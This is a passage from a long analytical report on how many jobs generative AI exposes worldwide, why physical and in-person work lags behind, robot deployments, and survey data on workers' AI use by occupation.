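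The answers to the other two questions are much less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each occupation needs a person because the work requires physical presence, legal responsibility or trust. A smaller version of the model estimated how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Richmond calls the results largely consistent with published research. But for schoolteachers, where a direct comparison exists, the model estimated an elasticity between −0.30 and −0.45, while a study of Wisconsin found −0.72. That gap does not change how teachers are classified, because both values are well short of one, but a gap that size would matter for occupations near the break-even point. The model rated demand for software developers among the most responsive to price. If that is wrong, 1.7 million jobs, nearly a tenth of the growing group, would probably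 move to the group that loses workers.

Similar doubts apply to the judgment about whether a job needs a person. Under Richmond's strict definition, a customer's preference for talking to a human is not enough. A looser definition would classify customer service representatives, who hold 2.6 million American jobs, as protected.

Richmond offers ChatGPT usage as a check, reporting about three times as much use in high-risk jobs as in jobs under less immediate pressure. This comparison is weak because the usage score counts only tasks that raters had already marked as exposed, and the high-risk group consists of jobs with many such tasks. Dividing each group's usage score by its exposure score corrects for this and gives 26 percent for high-risk jobs, 31 percent for growing jobs, 22 percent for reorganizing jobs and 23 percent for the rest. People in all four groups use ChatGPT roughly in proportion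 to what it can help with. That supports the exposure ratings but does little to support the judgments the framework adds about demand and human involvement.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells AI tools and benefits from a finding that they are useful in most jobs and a serious threat to fewer than one in five. The exposure ratings came from a paper with three OpenAI authors, OpenAI's models rated demand and human necessity, and the usage data are the company's own. When Richmond published the results, a full technical appendix was still to come. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and Richmond states that the categories are not forecasts of job losses. But an outsider would find it hard to check the split between 18, 24 and 12 percent, and easier to check the 54 percent total.

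### The count for the whole world

The most widely quoted worldwide estimate comes from the ILO's 2025 index. The index scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official classification of occupations from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate them, drawing on expert reviewers, AI models and a survey of 1,640 workers. It then categorizes each occupation by the average of its task scores and by how much they vary, measured by the standard deviation. Some occupations are classed as having no exposure or minimal exposure. Exposed occupations fall into four "gradients", from Gradient 1, where the average is low but a few tasks are highly automatable, to Gradient 4, where nearly all tasks score high.

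About a quarter of the world's jobs fall in one of the four exposure gradients, according to the ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?*. The share is 34 percent in high-income countries and 11 percent in low-income ones. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) puts only 3.3 percent of workers in the top category. Of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, nearly 880 million hold exposed jobs, close to the number who work in agriculture, forestry and fishing. About 116 million are in the top category.

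The quarter includes many workers outside offices, because the ILO's method uses the standard deviation of an occupation's task scores as well as their average. Suppose one occupation has eight tasks that score 0.1 and two that score 0.9, and another has ten tasks that all score 0.26. Both average 0.26, but the standard deviation is 0.32 for the first and zero for the second. The ILO's method is more likely to count the first as exposed, because AI could take over two of its tasks almost entirely. This is why the exposed group includes shop assistants and drivers, who do most of their work away from a keyboard.

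In a later ILO working paper, *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) applied the same index to 135 countries. About 17 percent of employment fell in Gradients 1 and 2, where they expect AI mainly to augment workers, and about 8 percent in Gradients 3 and 4, where they see a higher risk of automation. They put the total at 32 percent in the richest countries and 15 percent in the poorest. These figures differ a little from the 2025 ones, probably because the paper covers a different set of countries and uses scores from similar countries where detailed data were missing. Its data do not include China.

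Gmyrek and colleagues put the exposed share of American jobs at 30 percent or more, well below Richmond's 54 percent. The ILO's scores reflect whether AI could do a task itself, while Richmond's reflect whether it could halve the time a person needs. Many tasks meet only the second condition, which is easier to satisfy.

### Exposed but offline

A shop assistant without internet access cannot use a chatbot, whatever the occupation's exposure score. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore combined the scores with survey data on internet access. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed, but only a tenth of the people in them have internet access, so just 1.2 percent of workers are both online and in exposed jobs. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers hold exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

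The gap is widest in jobs that AI could assist. Shop assistants make up 6.7 percent of workers in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, but nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau. Across the countries with data, people who are offline hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs in Gradients 1 and 2, or 15 percent.

Clerical and other office workers in poor countries are much better connected to the internet. Among college graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 percent hold jobs in the two most automatable gradients, and 72 percent of those workers are already online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the losses from AI sooner than the gains. They also worry that office work, which brought many women in today's rich countries into paid employment, may never grow to the same size elsewhere if software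 does it first.

The surveys asked about internet access at home or for personal use, not at work, and a statistical model predicted access for 18 countries. The model was right for 83 percent of people in countries where its predictions could be checked. The numbers for individual poor countries are therefore rough, but the difference between Mali and Switzerland is far too large to come from such errors.

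Poor countries' exposure may also be overstated because the same job title covers different work. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries do less analytical and more manual work within the same occupation. A clerk in a middle-income country, for example, may spend much of the day handling paper documents. When the researchers adjusted each country's score for this, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking while Japan and Singapore rose. For developing countries, however, they estimated analytical and manual work largely from answers about computer use, with a formula based mostly on richer countries. Part of the measured difference in analytical work therefore reflects access to computers. This matters little for a worldwide count, because workers without computers have little use for chatbots whatever their tasks.

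### How the bar decides the answer

The strictest counts use records of actual AI use. The investment firm behind Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) set the bar at a score of 0.5 on Anthropic's observed exposure. That leaves 5.8 million American workers, just under 4 percent. Sorted by size, the estimates look like this:

| What counts as exposed | Source | Where | Share of workers or jobs |
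|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all tasks highly automatable (Gradient 4) | Párraga Pérez | World | 3.3% |
| Observed exposure of 0.5 or more | Apollo | United States | just under 4% |
| Half of tasks or more | Henseke and colleagues | Britain | 13% |
| High automation risk | Richmond | United States | 18% |
| Half of tasks or more | Eloundou and colleagues | United States | 19% |
| Any of the four gradients | ILO | World | 25% |
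| Any of the four gradients | ILO | High-income countries | 34% |
| Extensive use of AI possible | Richmond | United States | 54% |
| A tenth of tasks or more | Eloundou and colleagues | United States | 80% |
| A fifth of tasks or more | Henseke and colleagues | Britain | 94% |

The claim that most employment lies outside the tools' reach is true only in the upper rows of the table, which either count only jobs that are mostly exposed or cover the whole world. The right row depends on the question, with the upper rows better for judging which jobs might disappear and the lower rows for planning staff training. A common mistake is to use a figure from one end of the table to answer a question that calls for the other.

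The official American categories cannot show what share of workers hold exposed jobs, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics ranks occupations only against each other. Studies that divide occupations into quarters or fifths have the same limitation, since one group always ranks as the most exposed, whatever its actual level of exposure.

The shares also change over time, both because AI improves and because employment shifts between occupations. Henseke and colleagues applied the same ratings to British surveys from 2017 and 2023–24, so improvements in AI could not affect the comparison. Average exposure still rose by 1.8 percentage points, almost entirely because occupations that were already exposed grew faster than others.

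*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era*, a European Commission study first published in March 2026, tracks how exposure changed between 2008 and 2024. It covers 127 occupations and 108 work tasks, which it connects to 352 AI benchmarks by way of 14 cognitive abilities. It reports that exposure rose exponentially in every occupational category, and gives as the reason that almost every job involves handling information and solving problems. High-skilled occupations were more exposed than elementary ones. However, the study weights each benchmark by how much AI research there was on it, so part of the rise reflects a boom in research and not what tools can do in a workplace. It also does not estimate the share of workers in exposed jobs. The study is better evidence that exposure in elementary jobs can rise above zero than that those jobs are about to change.

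### Counting pay instead of people

All the figures so far count a chief executive and a dishwasher as one worker each. Counting pay gives a different picture, because exposed jobs tend to pay more. If exposed workers are a fraction *h* of all workers and earn on average *r* times as much as the others, their share of the wage bill is

*hr* / (*hr* + 1 − *h*)

Knowledge work accounts for 33.5 percent of American jobs and about 45 percent of total wages, which implies that knowledge workers earn about 1.6 times as much as other workers on average (*r* is about 1.6). The exposed share therefore rises from a third to nearly half when it is measured by pay instead of jobs, even though the same workers count as exposed. The difference could be larger worldwide, because exposed jobs are concentrated in countries where pay is generally higher. If the exposed quarter of the world's workers earned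 three times as much as the rest (a hypothetical ratio), they would receive half of the world's pay.

Managers account for about two thirds of the American gap between knowledge workers' share of jobs and their share of wages. They hold about 7 percent of jobs and receive about 15 percent of wages. The other knowledge groups hold about 26 percent of jobs and receive about 30 percent of wages, and many of those jobs are in office support, which mostly pays less than the average job. The argument from pay therefore depends on how far the tools reach managers. Gmyrek and colleagues place managers mainly in Gradients 1 and 2, where some tasks are exposed and others are not. For example, AI can draft a manager's budget report more easily than it can settle a dispute between two employees.

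Counting all of a manager's pay as exposed would therefore overstate the exposed share. It is more accurate to multiply each worker's pay by the exposed share of the job. Suppose an office canteen employs a manager paid $120,000 whose job is 40 percent exposed, a clerk paid $45,000 whose job is 80 percent exposed, and a cook paid $35,000 whose job is 5 percent exposed. If a job has to be half exposed to count, only the clerk's does, and the clerk is a third of the workers but receives 22.5 percent of the pay. Multiplying pay by exposure gives $85,750 out of $200,000, or 43 percent. Measuring pay instead of workers can thus lower or raise the share. It is likely to lower it for the strictest categories, because these contain many clerical jobs, and to raise it for categories broad enough to include managers and professionals.

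Headcounts are the right measure of how many people may have to change how they work, but pay is a better guide to how much employers could save with the tools, and so how much they will want to use them.

### Who the exposed workers are

Women are more exposed than men, mainly because of the occupations they work in. The ILO puts 10.4 percent of women's jobs worldwide in the two highest exposure gradients. In high-income countries, Gmyrek and colleagues find 17 percent of women and about 11 percent of men in those gradients. The shares in upper-middle-income countries are 10 and 6 percent. Jobs that AI might augment are spread more evenly between the sexes. In Britain, where the index measures time savings, women's average exposure is only about 2 percentage points higher than men's. The gap almost disappears when Henseke and colleagues compare people in the same detailed occupations.

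Education makes a larger difference. British graduates score about 10 points higher than people whose education ended with the exams usually taken at 16, a gap nearly as large as the typical spread of scores across all jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 32.5 percent of college graduates in low-income countries hold exposed jobs, against 37.7 percent in high-income countries. The gap is much wider among all workers, at 15 percent in low-income countries and 32 percent in high-income ones, largely because poor countries have few graduates.

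Exposure also rises with household income, most steeply in poor countries. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households hold exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth. Exposure rises much less steeply with income in Chile. The relationship with age is less consistent. In upper-middle-income countries, 10.4 percent of workers aged 16 to 35 hold jobs in the two highest exposure gradients, compared with 4.3 percent of those aged 56 to 65. In Britain, however, workers under 30 have slightly lower average exposure scores than the middle age groups.

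The most exposed occupations vary by index. The British index ranks information technology professionals and research and development managers first, and packers and bottlers last. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) extends that index to 35 European countries, where technology professionals and technicians rank first, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals, while refuse workers and food preparation assistants rank last. The ILO's highest exposure gradient consists mostly of clerical jobs. The rankings differ because the indexes measure different things. AI can save a software architect time on many tasks but cannot do most of them alone, whereas a data entry clerk has few tasks that AI cannot do. "The most exposed workers" can therefore mean well-paid professionals or clerks near the middle of the pay scale, depending on the index.

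Even a single index can mix the two groups. Researchers at the Upjohn Institute, an American center for employment research, measured exposure by 16 kinds of task and compared it with official job projections for 2024 to 2034. *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* reports that, among the most exposed occupations, those that usually require a bachelor's degree are projected to grow by 7.2 percent, while those that usually require some college are projected to shrink by 4.2 percent and those that usually require a high school diploma or less by 3.6 percent. An earlier summary from the institute, *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025), lists accountants and information security analysts among the growing occupations, and payroll clerks and data entry workers among the shrinking ones.

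## Why does generative AI do less for physical and in-person work?

Packers, refuse workers, cooks and home health aides rank at or near the bottom of the exposure indexes described above. The scoring rules are part of the reason, since software alone cannot lift a box or wash a patient. But engineers have connected computers to machines for decades, so the rules do not fully explain why the AI systems that now write programs do not also run machines that do the lifting.

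### Skills that leave no record

Generative AI learns from recorded examples, and office work routinely produces them in the form of finished letters, programs and spreadsheets. A model can learn very little about plastering from a finished wall, because nobody recorded how hard the plasterer pressed or how the angle of the trowel changed as the plaster dried.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this sort of skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists, for example, cannot say how they stay upright. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane built a theory of computers and jobs on that idea. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down its steps, as with bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. They expected computers to take over routine tasks, assist people with non-routine analytical tasks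 such as legal writing, and change little about non-routine manual tasks such as cleaning or driving a truck.

In office work, generative AI has undermined the theory that tasks are hard to automate when people can't write down the rules for doing them. Nobody can write down the rules for a tactful letter of refusal, yet language models learned to write one from millions of examples. Tacit knowledge is therefore a weak barrier wherever people have left enough examples of its results, but they mostly haven't done so for manual work.

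In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that programmers could get a computer to play checkers like an adult, but not to see and move like a one-year-old. He argued that the senses and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over very little time, so people underrate the difficulty of what they do without thinking. This pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, holds less well today, since software recognizes pictures well and robots can dance. *π0.5* (2025), from the robot software company Physical Intelligence, identifies the main difficulty as doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. Touch is also still hard. A robot that separates two pieces of fabric distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and fails to grip it if it uses too little, as Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*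 (2026) explains.

If missing records are the obstacle, supplying them should help. Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, tested this by having its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior. Figure ran the trials and chose the chores, so the 56 percent may overstate how well the robots do chores. The gap between the two models is better evidence, because choosing easy chores would presumably have helped both.

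*Project Go-Big*, from the robotics company Figure, describes a partnership to collect more recordings for a very large training set with Brookfield, a property company that owns over 100,000 homes. Video shows where a hand went but not how hard it gripped. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes robots with cameras in their palms and touch sensors in their fingertips, which could record grip force themselves. How quickly they can collect that data depends on how many robots are at work.

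### A body for every copy

Once a company has trained a chatbot, serving one more clerk takes only some extra computing, but someone has to build, deliver, charge and repair every extra robot. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that the biggest order received by Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, is worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The customer is a related party, so this may not be a market price, but Agility's managers gave investors an illustration that also works out to $100,000 a year, at $500,000 per robot over five years.

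Suppose a robot costs *R* a year, a worker costs *w* an hour, and the robot works at a fraction *v* of the worker's speed. The robot pays for itself if it works more than

*H* = *R* / (*wv*)

hours a year. With *R* at $100,000, a worker at $25 an hour (an assumed figure) and equal speed, *H* is 4,000 hours, or about two full-time shifts all year. At half speed it is 8,000 hours, and a year has only 8,760. A robot at this price needs a site that runs day and night and has a steady supply of the same task. Some warehouses fit that description, but homes don't. For a household that needs two hours of help a day, the robot would cost $137 an hour. A home model would probably be cheaper, but it would have to cost less than a fifth as much to compete with the $25 worker.

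Robots have one cost advantage over human workers. Every apprentice has to learn to wire a socket from the beginning, whereas a company can copy a skill from one robot to all others of the same design. The expense is in the robots themselves, since copying a skill costs almost as little as distributing a chatbot.

### Errors, licenses and human company

Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter can correct it before sending it, but a mistake in lifting a patient out of a bath can hurt the patient before anyone can correct it. In the survey behind O*NET OnLine's *Home Health Aides*, 44 percent of aides said a mistake they could not easily correct would be extremely serious, and another 20 percent chose "very serious". According to O*NET OnLine's *Electricians*, 73 percent of electricians meet hazardous conditions every day. Office errors can be just as harmful, as when someone types the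 wrong dose into a chart, but a nurse can check the entry before anyone acts on it, while an aide has no time for such a check once a patient is falling.

Law and custom also keep people in jobs. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* applies Richmond's three reasons for needing a person to 2,609 European occupation titles. The main reason is physical for 49 percent of them, regulatory (a license or legal responsibility) for 28 percent and relational (trust or care) for 9 percent, while 14 percent have none. Each title counts equally, however many workers it has. When several reasons applied to an American occupation, Richmond gave the physical one priority. If the European version did the same, the 9 percent understates how often customers want a person.

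Only the physical reason explains much of the low exposure, though. Richmond cites court reporters, who are among the most exposed workers on some measures even though most jurisdictions still require a human to certify each transcript. That requirement protects the job but doesn't make its tasks less exposed. Relational reasons are also less durable than they seem because they depend on customers' current preferences.

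### An electrician's task list

O*NET lists 21 tasks for electricians and rates the importance of each from 0 to 100. The table sorts them by what a chatbot on a phone could do. The sorting is a matter of judgment, as the 2023 ratings were, and an electrician might place a few tasks differently.

| What a chatbot can do | Electricians' tasks, with O*NET's importance rating |
|---|---|
| Most of the task | Preliminary sketches and cost estimates (68); records, reports and orders for supplies (68) |
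| The reading, planning or explaining in it | Preparing sketches or following blueprints (91); keeping a license current (83); planning the layout of wiring (80); directing and training workers (78); diagnosing faults (75); inspecting for hazards and code violations (75); advising managers whether equipment is safe to run (73) |
| Little or nothing | Placing conduit and pulling wires through it (91); working from ladders, scaffolds and roofs (89); using power tools and test equipment (88); assembling and installing equipment (86); connecting wires to breakers and transformers (83); testing circuits (78); installing ground leads (74); repairing or replacing wiring (73); making parts (72); helping in emergencies (71); fastening boxes to walls (68); digging trenches and lifting (65) |

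Fault-finding is a middle-row task that combines work a chatbot can help with and work done by hand. An electrician whose customer keeps losing power in the kitchen can describe the symptoms to a chatbot and get a list of likely causes and a sensible order for testing them. Someone still has to open the panel, put a meter on the right terminals and read it. The chatbot can then interpret the reading and suggest the next test. Its advice can't account for an extra cable that a previous owner ran behind the tiles unless the electrician finds it, and the advice may be wrong on a live circuit. Richmond suggests that such help could let less experienced workers take on harder problems in the field. If so, it would affect who can do the job more than how fast an expert does it.

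Counting the top row fully and the middle row at half gives 5.5 tasks out of 21, or 26 percent. Weighting the tasks by importance gives 25 percent. Both figures probably overstate the gain, because neither accounts for how long each task takes. In the O*NET survey, 96 percent of electricians said they use their hands continually or almost continually. If paperwork takes a tenth of the day (an invented share) and a chatbot halves that time, the time-saving formula gives about 5 percent more output per hour.

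Home health aides' tasks are even more physical, but the one O*NET rates as most important is keeping records of the patient's condition, at 87. An important task can take very little time, though. A chatbot can help with the records, plan meals for a prescribed diet, explain a disability to a family, and read aloud to a patient, which is part of another task. It can't help with bathing, dressing, toileting, feeding or changing bed linen. In a survey, 80 percent of aides said they work close enough to others to nearly touch them. Another 14 percent said they never work within 100 feet of anyone, which is hard to reconcile with bathing people, so these survey answers are rough. CareerFitter, a careers website, gives the occupation's score from Eloundou and colleagues as 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the middle occupation.

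### Driverless taxis

These scores don't account for robots, so a job could score near zero and still change a great deal if AI-powered machines began to work well. Driving is the best case to examine because economists once used it as their standard example of a manual task that computers could not do. In 2004, Levy and Murnane thought it hard to imagine anyone finding the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic.

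Waymo, a sister company of Google, now makes that turn many thousands of times a day without a driver. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulatory filings cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its service had reached 14 cities by that month (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

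Companies have to file these figures even when they are unfavorable, which makes them better evidence than a demonstration. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year, and rides for the whole quarter fell by 3 percent. Its collision rate dropped to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters. The regulator counts any contact, however slight, so the rate is not directly comparable with human drivers' crash statistics.

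The driverless taxi fleet is small compared with the workforce. Bloomberg's city figures, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. If each car did the work of three drivers, the fleet would replace about 11,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of the 13.7 million Americans in transport and material moving jobs. Driverless taxis show that AI can become able to do a manual task, but so far they provide little evidence about employment.

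### Robots in warehouses and factories

The most productive warehouse robots don't look like people. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base that only unloads trailers, has moved 50 million boxes at customers' sites and handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). These are the manufacturer's counts, but they cover paid work, not a trial.

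Humanoid robots are meant to do many jobs in places built for people, and companies are buying more of them. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, the research firm Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. However, Nexithon Technologies cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids customers installed last year were really working. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC is more positive about China, where she estimates that factories account for about half of demand and exhibitions and demonstrations for a fifth.

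The best-documented deployment is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where Agility's robot Digit lifts plastic totes from mobile robots onto conveyors for the logistics company GXO, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes. That averages about 120 a day over the 28 months since the two companies signed a commercial agreement in June 2024. A person moving one tote every 30 seconds would move that many in an hour. The average is rough, because GXO has not published the hours its robots worked and the total may be well above 100,000. Stretch robots unload about as many boxes in a day as the number of totes Digit is known to have moved in those 28 months.

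Agility's accounts are just as modest. Nexithon Technologies found that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026, sold no robots, and had three robots at GXO. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the humanoids had not yet produced a return and that he expected one in a couple of years. GXO will still put Agility's Digit robot into two more American sites from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). It has also signed a letter of intent with another manufacturer, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, provided the robots meet productivity and safety targets, as 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports. Even 1,000 robots would equal less than 1 percent of GXO's workforce of 150,000.

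Trial results look much better than these deployments. Apptronik's robot Apollo reached 96 percent of the human baseline in warehouse tests such as collecting parts into kits. In China, PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour factory trial, and cut the time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. An error-free run of that length suggests a true error rate below about 0.13 percent. Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97 percent success, and the company expects them to pay for themselves in 18 months. These are narrow tasks in prepared settings, and at 97 percent success a person still has to deal with about one piece in 33.

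Humanoid robots in car factories are between trial and routine use. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that earlier Figure robots contributed to more than 30,000 BMW cars and that 40 newer ones have since arrived at the same plant. That contribution could be as little as one small step per car. Audi is testing a humanoid that picks parts from bins and puts them in order for assembly, but the project is a proof of concept, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026).

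AI can do some in-person restaurant work without a robot. Taking a drive-through order is a conversation, so a speech model can do it while the cooks work as before. McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering at more than 100 American restaurants in 2024, but speech models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence of what they could do now. Even a perfect system would take over only one task in a job that also includes packing food, taking payment and cleaning.

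### Will physical work follow soon?

People who expect physical work to follow soon can point to the speed of recent gains. Figure's household trials suggest that recordings of human behavior can raise a robot's success rate in unfamiliar homes about sixfold, and companies have barely begun to make them. Factories are also ready to build the robots. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH opened a plant in September 2026 that it expects to produce more than 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Robots can also matter before they can do every task in an occupation, as Stretch shows.

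One reason to expect a long lag is that robots need to be very reliable. If a robot succeeds at each chore 56 percent of the time and failures are independent, it would get through five chores in a row without a failure only about 6 percent of the time. To get through 20 chores a day without a failure on 95 days out of 100, it would need to succeed at each one 99.7 percent of the time. Going from 56 to 99.7 percent could take far longer than going from 9 to 56, because the remaining failures come from rare situations that training data seldom include. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later the cars still need remote help and work only in selected cities. Driving is also a narrower task than housework, and roads follow common rules. Waymo's timeline is an imperfect guide, though, because newer learning methods arrived late in its history and may shorten the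 wait for other robots.

Even with perfect software, robots would take years to build in large numbers. If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that number every year, total deliveries will pass 10 million in 2033, or about 0.3 percent of the number of workers in the world. Three more years of doubling would bring the total to about 100 million. Under these assumptions, physical work changes little for most of a decade and then changes quickly, so the two cases differ partly over how long the doubling could last. It will not last long unless customers such as GXO start earning a return on the robots, which they are not doing at present.

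The evidence suggests a long lag for most physical jobs, with earlier change where the setting is controlled and the task repeats, as in warehouses, some factory steps and city driving. Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, reports that Kelleher wants better robot hands and doesn't need Olympic-level humanoids. Home care, the work of America's largest occupation, will likely change late because every home is different, a mistake can injure the patient, and few households have enough work for a costly machine.

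## Who uses generative AI at work?

Electricians and home health aides have few tasks that a chatbot can do for them, but a list of their tasks doesn't show how many of them use one anyway. Worker surveys are the best evidence of use by occupation because they record both a person's job and whether that person uses AI. Firm surveys don't collect data on individual workers, and AI companies' chat records usually don't include the user's job.

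### What workers report

In May 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share was 33 percent in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Both figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits and pays the respondents. They are given a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

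A programmer who works with AI all day and a shop manager who sometimes uses it to word a sign can both say yes when a survey asks whether they use it at work. Follow-up questions about how recently and how much they use it help distinguish them. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and workers used it for 6.3 percent of all working hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If those weekly users worked average hours, they used it for about 16 percent of their working time, or about six hours of a 40-hour week.

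The hours are rough estimates because respondents choose from broad brackets. Someone who used AI on all five days of a 40-hour week, for between 15 minutes and an hour each day, spent between 1.25 and 5 hours on it. The researchers take the midpoint, about 3.1 hours, or 7.8 percent of the week.

The polling company Gallup gets similar results with a different method. In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup draws large random samples from a panel it recruits itself. The February 2026 sample included 23,717 employees, as Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Gallup asks about AI in general and surveys only people who work for organizations, so the two surveys should not match exactly.

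A paid online panel may overstate AI use because people who fill in web surveys for money may be more at ease with computers than others in the same occupation, and weighting by occupation cannot correct for that. Bick and colleagues reply that their survey closely matches government surveys on earnings, job tenure and work from home, and that its rate of ChatGPT use matches a survey based on random home addresses, which includes people without internet access. This is good evidence for the national average but weaker evidence for manual occupations. The survey also misses some use, since some workers don't notice the AI built into their ordinary software.

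Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which draws on several surveys, including one by Hartley and co-authors, reports that growth has reversed in some recent workplace results. Neither of the two surveys above shows a reversal. The share of users in Gallup's data rose from 50 percent in February to 53 percent in August, so a general decline in use looks unlikely.

### Use by occupation

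*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly rates for each occupational group. The last column averages four quarters because the rates for smaller groups are noisy.

| Occupational group | Second quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Average of the four quarters to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 64.4% | 77.6% | 73.4% |
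| Management | 49.6% | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| Business and financial | 41.8% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| Production | 36.6% | 37.9% | 35.9% |
| Construction and extraction | 32.4% | 33.9% | 33.4% |
| Personal care and service | 14.6% | 20.8% | 24.9% |

Use rose by 13 to 22 percentage points in a year in the three office groups, but by less than two in production and construction. The personal care series is too erratic to show a trend. It fell from 37.3 to 20.8 percent in a single quarter, which is too fast to reflect a real change in workers' habits.

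In data pooled from four survey waves covering nearly 14,000 workers, the share using generative AI at work ranges from 87.3 percent for computer and information research scientists to 5.3 percent for animal caretakers. The share is close to 80 percent for software developers, chief executives and personal financial advisors. Gallup data in *AI Use at Work Slows Even as Power Users Lean In* show that nearly seven in ten senior leaders use AI at least occasionally, compared with four in ten employees who don't manage anyone.

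Occupation is still a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI. In Bick and colleagues' data, detailed occupation explains less than 18 percent of the variation in who uses it. The share of workers using AI is above 20 percent in more than four out of five occupations, but above 70 percent in only about one in six, and no single task has a usage rate above 70 percent.

Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, which draws on a nationally representative panel, finds that people with more education use AI more. Graduates' higher use probably reflects their jobs more than their schooling. Once Bick and colleagues account for the tasks a worker does, adding education, age, race and sex raises the explained share of variation in task-level use only from 11.2 to 12.7 percent.

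The American figures are not unusually high. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8 percent of workers in South Korea use generative AI for work. Use is highest among workers in their 20s and 30s. It is much lower among service, sales and manual workers than among professionals, managers and office staff.

### The clerks who don't use it

Exposure scores predict use fairly well across occupations, but the choice of score matters a great deal. The ability index of Felten, Raj and Seamans explains 53 percent of the variation in use. The broadest score from Eloundou and colleagues, which gives full weight to tasks that a chatbot can do only with additional software, explains 50 percent. Their narrowest score, which counts only tasks a chatbot can do alone, explains less than 5 percent.

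The largest misses are among clerks, the workers whom the ILO places in its top exposure category. Bick and colleagues used the broadest score to predict a rate for each occupation:

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |

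The researchers suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills, and that confidentiality rules and standardized procedures leave them little room to experiment. A survey of workers could also miss AI that does part of their former work without their using it, such as software an employer installs to answer a receptionist's routine calls. Low reported use is therefore good evidence that clerks have not taken up chatbots, but weaker evidence that AI has not affected their work.

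### How many physical and service workers use it

About a quarter of American physical and in-person service workers use generative AI for their jobs, though the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to a third.

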